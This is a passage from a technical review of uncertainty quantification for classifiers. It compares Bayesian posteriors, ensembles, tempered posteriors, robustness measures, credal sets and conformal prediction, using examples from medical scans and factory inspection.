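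The dip had practical consequences. When Fellaji and Pennerath used the epistemic estimate to tell CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, large networks trained on few images did worse than chance because the estimate was lower on the house numbers. Small networks trained on many images also did worse than chance, which Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain. Large networks trained on many images did well.

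Their expectation about the number of weights is questionable, because Bayesian uncertainty depends on the prior over functions, and adding weights need not make that prior broader. Tran and colleagues found that standard priors implied nearly constant functions in deeper networks. But an uncertainty estimate is hard to defend if it rises as the network is trained on more images of the same kind, or if it is lower for house numbers than for the objects in the training set.

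*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) offers a possible explanation, suggesting that a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones. An example with explicit averaging shows why this would reduce the spread. Suppose the predictions of 80 networks for a scan vary independently with a variance of 0.04. If we divide the networks into five groups of 16 and treat each group's average as a single prediction, the variance between the five averages is only 0.04/16 = 0.0025. The overall mean prediction and its error are unchanged, but the reported epistemic uncertainty is 16 times smaller.

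Kirsch demonstrated this collapse in ensembles of ensembles and found a similar one in wider networks of several types, including vision transformers. He also developed ways to split a large network into varied sub-models and recovered epistemic uncertainty from their disagreement. This supports his explanation and offers a practical remedy. However, the amount of disagreement depends on how the developer divides the network, much as it depends on the grouping of the 80 networks. Determining the right amount still requires an outside standard, such as the repeated labels that Johnson and colleagues used.

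### Estimates from separate sources

Results are more encouraging for methods that don't derive both estimates from one second-order prediction. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) uses *concept bottleneck* classifiers, which first predict features that people can understand, called concepts, and then predict the class from them. For a restaurant review, the concepts might be whether it praises the food, the service, the ambiance and the noise level.

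CREDENCE uses five small prediction modules that share one pretrained language model, and the variance among their predictions is the epistemic estimate. The aleatoric estimate comes from a separate output, which learns to predict how much human annotators disagree about each concept. On restaurant reviews, this output had a correlation of 0.785 with the share of annotators who had marked a concept "unknown", compared with 0.356 for the best standard method.

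Changing one part of the system barely affected the other estimate. The table's first numerical column gives the correlation between the epistemic estimate and classification errors, and the second gives the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and the share of "unknown" answers.

| Version | Epistemic with errors | Aleatoric with "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 modules | 0.189 | 0.778 |
| 5 modules (standard) | 0.287 | 0.785 |
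| 15 modules | 0.312 | 0.776 |
| 5 modules, no aleatoric output | 0.285 | 0.356 |

Mukherjee and colleagues also replaced the predicted values of the most uncertain concepts with the correct values. Accuracy rose by an average of 18.9 percentage points over two datasets when they chose concepts by the aleatoric estimate, compared with 4.3 points when they chose by the epistemic estimate. They conclude that the two estimates identify different concepts.

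These experiments show that a system can produce two uncertainty estimates that respond to different changes. They don't support the entropy formula, because CREDENCE doesn't use it to separate the estimates. The independence in the table is largely a result of the design, because the two estimates come from different parameters with different training targets. Removing one output should therefore have little effect on the other.

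The correction experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The procedure replaces the five most uncertain concepts, but the restaurant dataset has only four, so either ranking would mean replacing all of them. The other dataset, of film reviews, has concept labels from a language model and no record of annotator disagreement, so the aleatoric output could not be trained on human disagreement. The gap between the two strategies was largest on this dataset (19.1 points against 2.1).

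The correlation with the "unknown" answers is the most convincing result. It is plausible because several people had labelled each review, so the aleatoric output was trained on a direct measure of ambiguity. A version trained without annotator disagreement, using a loss that estimates noise from the ordinary labels, still reached a correlation of 0.523. Some ambiguity is evidently visible in the text itself, but the repeated labels raised the correlation considerably.

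A review can also be ambiguous to annotators without making classification errors unavoidable. Among reviews with low epistemic estimates, the classifier was right on 86% of those with high aleatoric estimates and 79% of those with low ones. If the aleatoric output measured chance in the final label, accuracy should have been lower on the reviews with high aleatoric estimates. The output measures uncertainty about the concepts, which may not matter for the overall rating. For example, a review that consists only of "Disappointing." is clearly negative, even though readers can't tell what was wrong with the restaurant.

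The epistemic estimate was tested less directly. Its correlation of 0.287 with errors corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.68, modestly better than the roughly 0.62 of a comparable ensemble. Since errors can come from ignorance or chance, the correlation doesn't show that the estimate isolates ignorance. The five modules also share a language model and a training set, so they will tend to agree on any mistake that comes from either.

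## How Bayesian methods perform on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The strongest argument for a Bayesian target concerns inputs that validation didn't cover. Suppose a hospital validates a classifier on scans from its own machines and then buys a new machine whose images look different. The validation results don't cover these images, and nobody has labelled any of them yet. A posterior still gives a second-order prediction for every possible scan, including kinds nobody has tested. Where the training data leave many models plausible, those models should disagree, so the spread of their predictions should widen, giving the hospital a warning before any errors come to light.

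The argument works only if the posterior and the approximations developers can feasibly compute both widen on unfamiliar inputs. The extra spread also has to appear where the predictions are worse, or the hospital will send the wrong scans to its radiologists.

### What a posterior does without data

In the simplest case, a developer considers one type of scan by itself. The training data contain $N$ scans of this type, of which $s$ are positive. The prior for the share of positives is a Beta distribution, with a parameter $\alpha$ that sets how strongly it pulls the estimate towards one half. The posterior then has mean and variance

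$$m = \frac{s+\alpha}{N+2\alpha}, \qquad v = \frac{m(1-m)}{N+2\alpha+1}$$

*Calibrated and uncertain?* uses these formulas to show how much the mean and spread depend on the prior. With $\alpha = 1$, the prior is uniform, as in the earlier coin example. If there are no scans of this type, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.29, so the spread is wide where data are missing, as the argument requires. But as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the mean after a single positive scan moves toward 1 and the standard deviation toward 0.

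A cautious prior biases estimates on familiar inputs. If 90% of scans of a familiar type are positive and the developer has ten of them, the estimate with $\alpha = 1$ will average 0.83. Only $\alpha = 0$ avoids this bias, so no choice of $\alpha$ gives both unbiased estimates and a sensible answer without data. With 1,000 scans the average is 0.899, so this trade-off matters mainly for rare types.

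A real classifier also has to generalise from one type of scan to another, and the prior determines how far it does. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that high confidence far from the data may be justified if the log-odds of a class are known to be a linear function of the inputs. The spread widens away from the data when the prior allows the function to behave differently there, and Bayes' rule alone doesn't cause this.

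Some shifts also leave the images looking the same. Suppose a certain shadow means disease in 80% of patients at one hospital but only 40% at another, which treats many people with harmless scars. A million training scans from the first hospital will produce a posterior tightly concentrated near 0.8, and it will stay there, just as tight, when the classifier is used at the second. As *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* explains, even perfect knowledge of the training distribution isn't enough to tell how far a new distribution differs from it. Measuring that difference requires labelled cases from the new setting.

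### Networks far from their training data

*Calibrated and uncertain?* also tested whether uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The researchers simulated points in a plane, so they knew the true class probabilities, and trained six methods on up to 10,000 of them. Four methods used neural networks: two kinds of ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, and a network that outputs a second-order prediction directly. The other two were a Gaussian process classifier and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models how the points of each class are distributed. Most of the training points lay within 20 or 30 units of the centre, depending on the dataset. The distant test points were either 80 to 120 or 700 to 1,000 units away.

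All six methods were fairly well calibrated near the data. On the distant points, the networks nearly always gave one class a probability close to 1 with almost no spread. The Gaussian process gave about 0.5 with a large spread. The Dirichlet process mixture also had a large spread, but its mean prediction drifted towards 1 as the training set grew, which the researchers suspected was a numerical error.

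The networks used the ReLU activation function, which makes their raw scores linear far from the data. Suppose three ensemble members score a point at distance $x$ as $0.4x$, $0.5x$ and $0.6x$. With two classes, a score $z$ becomes a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

| Distance | Scores | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.69, 0.73, 0.77 |
| 20 | 8, 10, 12 | 0.9997, 0.99995, 0.999994 |

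The scores differ ten times as much at the larger distance, but the probabilities hardly differ. Using a bounded activation function instead sometimes raised the uncertainty on distant points without reducing accuracy, but not reliably.

More caution didn't always make the estimates more accurate. In the outer part of the ordinary test data, the Gaussian process and the Dirichlet process mixture were too cautious, giving estimates too close to 0.5. On one of the two main datasets, the networks extrapolated almost perfectly there because the true probabilities happened to follow the same course as their extrapolations.

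The researchers warn against generalising from a few two-dimensional datasets, but the results support part of the argument for a Bayesian target. Methods with nearly the same validation results on familiar data behaved in opposite ways on distant points, so validation did not predict which methods would become more cautious there. The nonparametric Bayesian methods did, but they are hard to scale up. The approximations built from neural networks need less computation, but they mostly failed to signal that the distant points were unfamiliar.

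### Calibration as images change

Real inputs usually change less drastically. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) became the standard comparison for such cases. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The labels stayed valid, so the researchers could measure accuracy and expected calibration error on all 80 versions of each test set. The methods they compared included ordinary softmax probabilities, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and variational inference.

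Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the distortion increased. The methods had similarly low calibration errors under mild distortion, but ensembles were the best calibrated and the most accurate under stronger distortion. Most of the ensembles' benefit came from the first five networks, and doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't produce the same benefit.

Temperature scaling fitted on ordinary validation images gave good calibration on similar images but much poorer calibration as the images became more distorted. It still worked considerably better than no correction. A hospital that recalibrates its classifier at one site therefore cannot assume that the correction will work at another.

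Of the methods Ovadia and colleagues tested on handwritten digits, variational inference was the least accurate on ordinary test images. But when they rotated or moved the digits far enough, it had by far the best Brier score, a squared-error scoring rule, and made fewer confident errors. Selecting a method by its accuracy on ordinary test images would therefore have ruled out the one that performed best on the shifted images.

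The tests also included images that belonged to none of the classes. With most methods, networks trained on digits were highly confident when given letters. A method that did well on one kind of unfamiliar input didn't necessarily do well on another. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were given house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy, but ensembles were better calibrated on strongly distorted photographs.

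These experiments confirm that good validation results may not carry over. They also show how a developer can extend validation, by distorting labelled images before release and measuring the results. Such a test can't cover changes nobody has thought of, so the Bayesian argument still has some force. But the ensembles' success is evidence about measured calibration, whether ensembles are classed as non-Bayesian, as Ovadia and colleagues listed them, or as Bayesian, as Wilson counts them.

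### Tempered posteriors

If the posterior is the right target, computing it more accurately should improve predictions. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found the opposite. They sampled weights from a family of distributions with a "temperature" $T$:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the posterior. A lower temperature gives a "cold" posterior, which concentrates more heavily on the favoured settings. In the earlier example with two weight settings, the posterior odds of two to one in favour of A become $2^{10}$ to one at $T = 0.1$, as if each of the three training scans had occurred ten times. The mean prediction for the new scan rises from 0.7 to 0.9, and the spread almost disappears.

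Wenzel and colleagues cooled the posterior of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and of another kind of network on film reviews. On CIFAR-10, cooling below $T = 0.1$ improved accuracy and average log loss, and the improvement held down to $T = 0.0001$. Calibration error also fell. On the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. On both datasets, the posterior at $T = 1$ predicted worse than a single network trained normally.

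The researchers developed two diagnostics to test whether faulty sampling explained the problem with real data, and concluded that the sampler was simulating the posterior accurately. They also generated artificial data from the model and its prior, and $T = 1$ performed best on those data. Since the Bayesian calculation worked as theory predicts when its assumptions were true, the problem seemed to lie in the prior or the likelihood.

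*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), one of several later explanations, attributes the advantage of cold posteriors to how people assemble benchmark datasets. For instance, if an image enters the dataset only when five annotators agree on it, its single recorded label represents five matching labels, so the likelihood should count it five times. Adding noise to the labels destroys this pattern. The advantage of cold posteriors then vanished and eventually reversed, as the theory predicted.

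*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), by Izmailov and colleagues, attributes the apparent benefit of cold posteriors mostly to data augmentation, the practice of also training on altered copies of each image. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with the whole training set at every step, the most precise sampling method available, and found that cold posteriors were unnecessary for near-optimal performance and sometimes harmful. Data augmentation is a good explanation for results on photographs, but less obviously for results on film reviews, which can't be flipped or cropped.

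In a more philosophical reply, *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that someone who believes their model is misspecified should not condition on it as if it were correct, so a tempered posterior may express their beliefs better than the standard one. That is reasonable if they set the temperature according to that belief, but developers usually try several temperatures and keep the one that best predicts held-out data.

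*The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023) suggests the simpler explanation that Bayesian inference doesn't readily guarantee good performance on new data. Existing theorems describe how a posterior concentrates as data accumulate, which is different from scoring well on a finite test set. The paper also argues that tempering does more than correct a faulty assumption about label noise, because the best temperature depends on the network's particular weights.

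The dispute has greatly weakened the original claim, since at least part of the effect came from augmentation and labelling. But it still matters a good deal for unfamiliar inputs, because a developer who lowers the temperature to improve results on validation images also changes the spread of predictions on images unlike any of them, where there are no labels to support the change.

### Closer approximations and new scanners

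Averaging over even a near-exact posterior can perform badly when inputs change. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) examines shifts in which the images change but the relation between image and label does not.

Suppose every training scan has a black border of 100 pixels with the value zero. The weights on these pixels are always multiplied by zero during training, so the data can't change their distribution from the prior, for example an independent Gaussian with variance 1 for each weight. If a new scanner produces white borders with the value 1, the border adds the sum of these 100 weights to the score. This sum varies across draws from the posterior with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} = 10$.

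A scan that would have received a probability of 0.9 has a score of about 2.2, which is small by comparison, so most settings of the weights now give it a probability near 0 or near 1. The mean prediction falls to about 0.59. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would have set the border weights to zero, so the network would still give 0.9.

The posterior widened on an input unlike the training data, as the argument implies it should. This extra uncertainty is useful if the new scanner is in a ward with different patients, but harmful if the white border means nothing, because it then hides a correct prediction. The training data don't contain enough information to determine which is the case. Someone who knows about scanners could tell, but a standard Gaussian prior contains none of that knowledge.

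Lowering the temperature to $T = 0.01$ cuts the variance of the border weights by a factor of 100, so the random term has a standard deviation of 1 and the mean prediction is about 0.87. A temperature chosen for its results on black-bordered scans would therefore also determine how the classifier reacts to white-bordered ones.

Sampling from the posterior used to take too much computation for most developers. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!* that this has changed. They report that once training has found a good starting point for each chain of samples, sampling takes roughly as long as the training did, rather than the 10 or 100 times as long it took in the past. Some of the results they collected from several recent papers appear below. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet, and weight averaging combines several stages of one training run into a single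 network.

| Network and task | Measure | Compared method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Log predictive density (higher is better) | Ensemble: −0.30 | −0.26 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Ensemble: 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | Log predictive density | Ensemble: −0.99 | −0.77 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | Accuracy | Ensemble: 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Calibration error | Weight averaging: 0.014 | 0.005 |
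| Llama 3, fine-tuned | AUROC for spotting unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary training: 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | Loss on English (lower is better) | Ordinary training: 4.20 | 4.40 |

The figures are good practical reasons to use sampling. Only one of them, the 0.95 for Llama 3, is about unfamiliar inputs, and that test compared sampling with ordinary training rather than with an ensemble, the strongest method in the 2019 tests. Sampling also made Llama 3 slightly worse at predicting English.

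Every measure in the table is operational. Lower calibration error is a good reason to use sampling, but it doesn't show that the samples represent the correct posterior. In Wenzel and colleagues' experiment, their sampling method also had better accuracy and calibration than the alternatives at $T = 0.0001$, although the distribution it sampled was by construction not the posterior.

Sommer and Rügamer concede that fully exploring the posterior is still unsolved. They also play down the usual correction for errors from finite step sizes, because it wastes most of the samples in large networks. Their pragmatism is sensible, but it means that the case for the method depends more on its test results than on proof that it has found the posterior.

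### Fitting the spread to labelled cases

JUCAL, the method of Heiss and colleagues, sets the spread openly by test performance. Temperature scaling has one adjustable constant, so it makes an ensemble more confident or less confident everywhere. An ensemble may need to become more confident on familiar inputs and less confident on unfamiliar ones, so JUCAL uses two constants. If member $m$ gives an input the raw scores $f_m$ and the members' average is $\bar f$, the adjusted scores are

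$$\frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_m - \bar f)}{c_1}$$

Raising $c_1$ flattens every member's probabilities, and raising $c_2$ increases the disagreement between members. The method converts the adjusted scores to probabilities, averages them over the members, and sets $c_1$ and $c_2$ to maximize the likelihood of the labels in a validation set.

The three members with scores $0.4x$, $0.5x$ and $0.6x$ show why this can help. With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 6$, their scores become $-0.1x$, $0.5x$ and $1.1x$. At distance 2, the mean prediction barely changes, from 0.73 to 0.69. At distance 20, it drops from almost 1 to 0.71. The members' raw scores already disagreed more at the distant point, and the adjustment makes that disagreement visible in the probabilities.

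Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on several image datasets and on language models fine-tuned for six text classification tasks, using either all or a tenth of the training data for each task. On the text tasks, JUCAL reduced the average log loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. Ensembles of five models with JUCAL usually did better than temperature-scaled ensembles of fifty. For the larger ensembles, the epistemic estimate fell with more training data on all six tasks, while the aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend, which is how the two should behave.

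Some of the benefit doesn't require the second constant, since a simpler method that only rescales each member before averaging also improved the ranking of cases. The large tests used held-out data of the same kind as the validation set, while the examples of cautious behaviour far from the data came from simulated toy problems.

Validation labels can help to choose $c_2$ because changing how much the ensemble members disagree also changes their mean prediction. A value chosen this way should give good mean predictions on the validation cases, but the members may still disagree by the wrong amount, and the value may not suit a new scanner. If the members hardly disagree on any validation case, almost any $c_2$ will fit those cases about equally well, but the choice could matter greatly on other inputs.

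A study of factory inspection shows how differently two methods can set the spread. In *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise printing defects on electric shavers. They had only 10 to 15 real training images of each defect and generated the rest artificially. One classifier approximated a Bayesian neural network by putting distributions over the weights in its final stages, and the other was an ensemble of five networks. Both classified all 16 test images correctly when distinguishing fingerprints from smudges.

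| Training images per class | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty, Bayesian | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Epistemic uncertainty, ensemble | 0.012 | 0.032 | 0.070 |
| Calibration error, Bayesian | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Calibration error, ensemble | 0.060 | 0.026 | 0.037 |

On a test with no mistakes, higher confidence always lowers the calibration error, which is why the Bayesian classifier looks much better calibrated. But a classifier with a true error rate of 5% would get all 16 images right 44% of the time. At that error rate, the ensemble's average confidence of about 0.94 with 50 images would be close to ideal, and the Bayesian classifier's near-certainty would be too high.

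Sapoutzoglou and colleagues attribute the 0.00 to the estimation method, whose repeated passes through a single confident model all agreed, rather than to a real absence of uncertainty. When they added a third defect, interrupted printing, the Bayesian classifier trained on 500 images per class got 4 of 24 test images wrong, but its average epistemic uncertainty was only 0.0016. The ensemble got 6 wrong, with an average of 0.0275.

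The study used too few images to show which method is better in general. It also did not test whether uncertainty rises on a type of defect missing from the training data, which is the warning that matters most to the factory. Showing interrupted prints to the two-class models would have been a natural test.

### How much change a prediction can survive

Nobody can measure an unknown shift in advance, so some researchers ask how large a shift would have to be to change the classifier's answer. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, call a prediction reliable if it would stay the same under a large change in the model, regardless of how much uncertainty there actually is.

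One of their measures mixes the classifier's joint distribution of classes and features, $P$, with an arbitrary distribution that has weight $\varepsilon$. It then finds the smallest $\varepsilon$ that can change the predicted class for a case with features $f$. The most damaging distribution puts all its weight on the same features and the runner-up class. Let $\Delta$ be the probability of the predicted class together with $f$, minus that of the runner-up together with $f$. The two classes tie when $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta = \varepsilon$, so the measure is

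$$\varepsilon = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}$$

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain combination of symptoms, and the classifier gives the two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for these patients. Then $\Delta$ = 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the prediction stays the same under any contamination below about 5.7%. Suppose another combination occurs in one patient in a thousand, and the classifier gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Then $\Delta$ = 0.001 × 0.98 = 0.00098, and contamination of 0.1% is enough to change the prediction. The second prediction is less reliable by this measure because its combination of symptoms is much rarer.

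*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* compared this measure, and another that perturbs the classifier's individual parameters, with six uncertainty measures on 14 small tabular datasets. It scored each measure by the classifier's average accuracy over all rejection rates, which is one minus the AURC. For a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that the features are independent within each class, the parameter-based measure was best on 6 of the 14 datasets. With the training data reduced to 50 cases and a fifth of the feature values corrupted, it was best on 9.

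The measure based on the whole joint distribution usually did poorly alone, perhaps because rare cases are not necessarily hard. But under ordinary conditions, ranking cases by a weighted combination of this measure and the aleatoric estimate did better than either alone on 8 datasets and matched the better of the two on 4. This suggests that the measure contains information the aleatoric estimate lacks.

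These results come from simple classifiers, discrete features and artificial corruption, and the researchers hope to extend the method to images. A prediction that can survive 5.7% contamination is safe only if the new hospital differs by less than that, and the hospital has to judge whether it does, because the robustness measure does not measure the difference. The advantage of the measure is that nobody has to present a guess about an unmeasured shift as an estimate.

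### Representing ignorance by a set of probabilities

Some critics object that no single probability distribution can express ignorance. Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence Is Essential*, argue that a classifier should start from the assumption that anything is possible and use evidence only to reduce that ignorance. In their roulette example, a Bayesian who knows nothing about the wheel may assign nearly equal probabilities to all the numbers, and so may one who has good evidence that the wheel is fair. They say that averaging over the posterior hides this difference in knowledge.

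This criticism is fair for a system that acts only on the mean prediction. The full second-order prediction distinguishes the two cases, since it is wide for the unknown wheel and narrow for the well-tested one. Manchingal and Cuzzolin acknowledge that Bayesian models with several levels can represent such uncertainty.

Their objection is stronger against the prior. Someone who puts a uniform prior on the share of positives has committed to a 10% chance that the share is above 0.9, and a person who knows nothing has no reason for that figure. The proposed alternative is a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions among which the system doesn't choose. For a simple version, take all the Beta priors whose two parameters add up to 2. After $s$ positives in $N$ scans, the posterior means cover the interval

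$$\left[\frac{s}{N+2},\ \frac{s+2}{N+2}\right]$$

With no scans, the interval runs from 0 to 1. After 8 positives in 10 it runs from 0.67 to 0.83, and after 800 in 1,000 from 0.798 to 0.800. The intervals clearly distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence for an even chance. But the developer had to choose the number 2, and a larger number would make the intervals shrink more slowly. If the set included every possible prior, including those that give one answer a probability of 1, the interval would never shrink.

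The formula also doesn't specify which scans count as the same type. To give a wide interval for images from a new scanner, the classifier has to treat them as relevantly different from familiar ones, which requires the same kind of assumption as a prior over functions. A set can represent ignorance more accurately, but only after the system has detected that ignorance by other means.

The set must also lead to a decision eventually. For comparisons with other methods, Manchingal and Cuzzolin reduce it to a single probability at its centre. For the interval from 0 to 1, that probability is 0.5, the same as the Bayesian average. The interval's width helps only if another part of the system responds to it, for example by making a self-driving car slow down.

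As an illustration, they show two difficult photographs that a standard network misclassified with 87% and 95% confidence. Their own model also misclassified both, but with confidence below 33%. Low confidence is desirable on these images, but a comparison of methods would also need each model's confidence when it is right, since a model with low confidence in everything would look equally good here.

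### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar images

All these proposals try to detect unfamiliar inputs by measuring uncertainty about the label, which may be the wrong measure. A blurred scan from a hospital's usual machine is familiar even though its diagnosis is uncertain, while an obvious fracture may leave no doubt about the diagnosis in a sharp scan from a new machine. The hospital may need to know both when a diagnosis is uncertain and when an input is unfamiliar, and a single score that is high for the first scan and low for the second does not detect unfamiliarity.

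*Calibrated and uncertain?* raises the possibility that classifiers trained only to predict labels will never reliably produce uncertainty that depends on how common an input is. Their training rewards good class probabilities for the inputs they see but doesn't reward estimating how often such inputs occur. The paper suggests using anomaly detection or a model of the input distribution for that purpose. Mucsányi and colleagues tested one such detector, the Mahalanobis score.

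For some inputs, uncertainty about the class isn't well defined. A network trained on CIFAR-10 has to divide its probability among ten kinds of object, none of which is a house number. An image of a house number has no true probabilities over those ten classes, so no way of dividing the probability is right or wrong. The user wants the network to reject the image.

A Bayesian can reply that detecting novelty is less useful to a hospital than knowing when a diagnosis is uncertain. A detector trained only on scans with black borders will flag every scan with a white one, although the diagnosis may be just as clear. A posterior from a well-chosen prior would widen only where the change might affect the diagnosis. This argument is sound in principle, but it requires the developer to know which changes are harmless and put that knowledge into the prior, and a developer who knows this could also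 build it into a detector.

The shaver factory plans to use both. A separate detector, trained on 50 images of good shavers, checks for abnormalities before the classifier names the defect. The detector can flag a new type of defect, but it doesn't distinguish new defects from known ones. The classifier can assign only the existing labels, so unless its uncertainty rises, it will give the new defect a wrong label with high confidence.

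## Operational criteria as a standard for release

A hospital has to decide whether to use a classifier, however the classifier computes its uncertainty. It can base that decision on the classifier's measured record, and the argument for doing so has three premises.

1. The people who rely on a classifier need dependable outcomes, such as few missed diseases.
2. Developers can measure how dependable the outcomes are.
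3. Measurements on representative cases carry over to the cases the classifier meets in use.

If all three are true, hospitals have good reason to base release on these measurements. Other factors may still be relevant, especially when there are few test cases.

A classifier can be "dependable" in several senses. *Loss-size and Reliability Trade-offs Amongst Diverse Redundant Binary Classifiers* (Salako, 2020) shows that two classifiers with the same expected loss can fail at very different rates. Suppose a missed disease carries a loss of 100 units, a false alarm carries a loss of 1, and each classifier has an expected loss of 0.5 units per scan. If the first makes only false alarms, it is wrong on half of all scans. If the second makes only misses, it is wrong on one scan in 200. A hospital that compares accuracy will prefer the second, while one most concerned about missed diseases will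 prefer the first. Salako proves that, for a given expected loss, the classifier with the fewest failures is the one whose failures are all of the kind with the largest loss. An operational standard therefore has to specify which failures it limits.

### Reliability as justification

*Reliabilism*, a philosophical theory associated with Alvin Goldman, supports the operational view. It holds that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. People trust their eyesight in good light without knowing how the retina works. Similarly, a doctor could be justified in believing a classifier's diagnosis because the classifier is usually right, even if nobody can explain how it reached that diagnosis.

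Coherence and reliability can each occur without the other. Dawid's temperature forecaster, who kept to even odds after 80 failures in 100 days, was coherent but unreliable. An ensemble with no explicit prior may be very reliable even though its probabilities do not represent anyone's beliefs.

Durán's unpublished manuscript *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* adapts reliabilism to software. He looks for three kinds of "reliability indicators": the technical robustness of the algorithm, its place in scientific practice, and its acceptance by relevant communities after debate. None of these requires access to the algorithm's inner workings. They come in degrees, and later experience can overturn them.

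Durán denies that high accuracy is enough. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs, 730 of them of people convicted of or wanted for crimes. It distinguished the two groups with a score of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán argues that they still had no justification for inferring from someone's face that the person is a criminal.

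He reads the 0.954 as the share of faces classified correctly, but it is an AUROC, which measures ranking. A larger problem is the mix of cases in the dataset. Suppose the network flags 90% of the convicted or wanted group and 10% of everyone else. About 85% of the people it flags in the dataset would belong to that group, but only about 8% would in a population where the group makes up 1%. Someone who judges classifiers purely by results could therefore reject this one, because the test cases did not represent the people it would be used on.

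Durán further objects that the labels record convictions and warrants rather than crimes, so collecting more of them wouldn't show whether the network detects criminality. Somebody has to judge whether the recorded outcome is the one that matters, because a test score can't show that.

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, suggest that computational reliabilism may presuppose what it is meant to provide. A history of successful use and the trust of experts are good evidence of reliability when a field has settled standards for using such systems. But classifiers often unsettle those standards. Legal scholars, for instance, disagree about how far judges should rely on algorithmic risk scores, so a judge's trust in one is weak evidence that the trust is deserved.

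### From past cases to future ones

A classifier may have read 950 of 1,000 past scans correctly, but the hospital needs to know how it will do on future ones. This is a version of the problem of induction, and the practical difficulty is deciding which future cases resemble the tested ones. A classifier might be right on 95% of all scans but only 70% of those from portable machines. A patient scanned on a portable machine would then have much less reason to trust it than the overall figure suggests.

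Grote and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosopher Stefan Buijsman to measure reliability over a range of circumstances similar to the case at hand. The range has to be large enough to rule out success by accident. Choosing the range requires a measure of similarity, which is an assumption much like the one a Bayesian makes in choosing a prior over functions.

If the test cases and the future cases come at random from the same population, statistics provides a definite guarantee. For a classifier tested on $N$ independent cases, Hoeffding's inequality states that

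$$P\big(|\text{observed accuracy} - \text{true accuracy}| \ge \delta\big) \le 2e^{-2N\delta^2}$$

With 1,000 cases, the chance of an error of five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%, however the classifier works. As Grote and colleagues point out, this holds only before anyone draws the sample. The sample drawn may still be unrepresentative and therefore misleading, although this seldom happens with large samples.

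The guarantee also fails if developers use the test cases to choose the classifier. Suppose they try 100 candidates, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on the same 1,000 cases. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best will typically score about 92.4%, purely by luck. Grote and colleagues conclude that a developer can use a test set only once.

A Bayesian can correctly object that the data don't supply the belief that future cases will be like the tested ones, so no release decision is free of assumptions. De Finetti based his account of learning from experience on such a judgement, *exchangeability*, under which every ordering of the cases is equally probable. A tester who relies on exchangeability still needs no prior over weights and no likelihood for the labels, and a Bayesian who trains a network on past scans usually makes a similar assumption.

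### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction illustrates how much exchangeability can guarantee without a correct model. It converts a classifier's output into a set of classes that contains the true class at a chosen rate, called the *coverage*. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version, *split* conformal prediction. With 999 labelled cases that the classifier hasn't seen and a target coverage of 90%, it works as follows.

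1. Give each case a score of one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its true class. A healthy patient with a probability of 0.7 for "healthy" scores 0.3.
2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold, $q$.
3. For a new scan, include every class with a probability of at least $1-q$.

In general, with $n$ calibration cases and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

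The proof uses only the order of the scores. The new scan also has a score, although nobody knows it until the diagnosis arrives. If all 1,000 cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the order, so it is among the 900 smallest with probability 0.9. The set contains the true class exactly when the new score is among those 900. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that the coverage is exactly 900/1,000 if no two scores are equal.

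If the threshold in the pneumonia example were 0.85, the sets would include every class with a probability of at least 0.15.

| Probabilities: healthy, viral, bacterial | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | Healthy |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Healthy, viral |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | All three |

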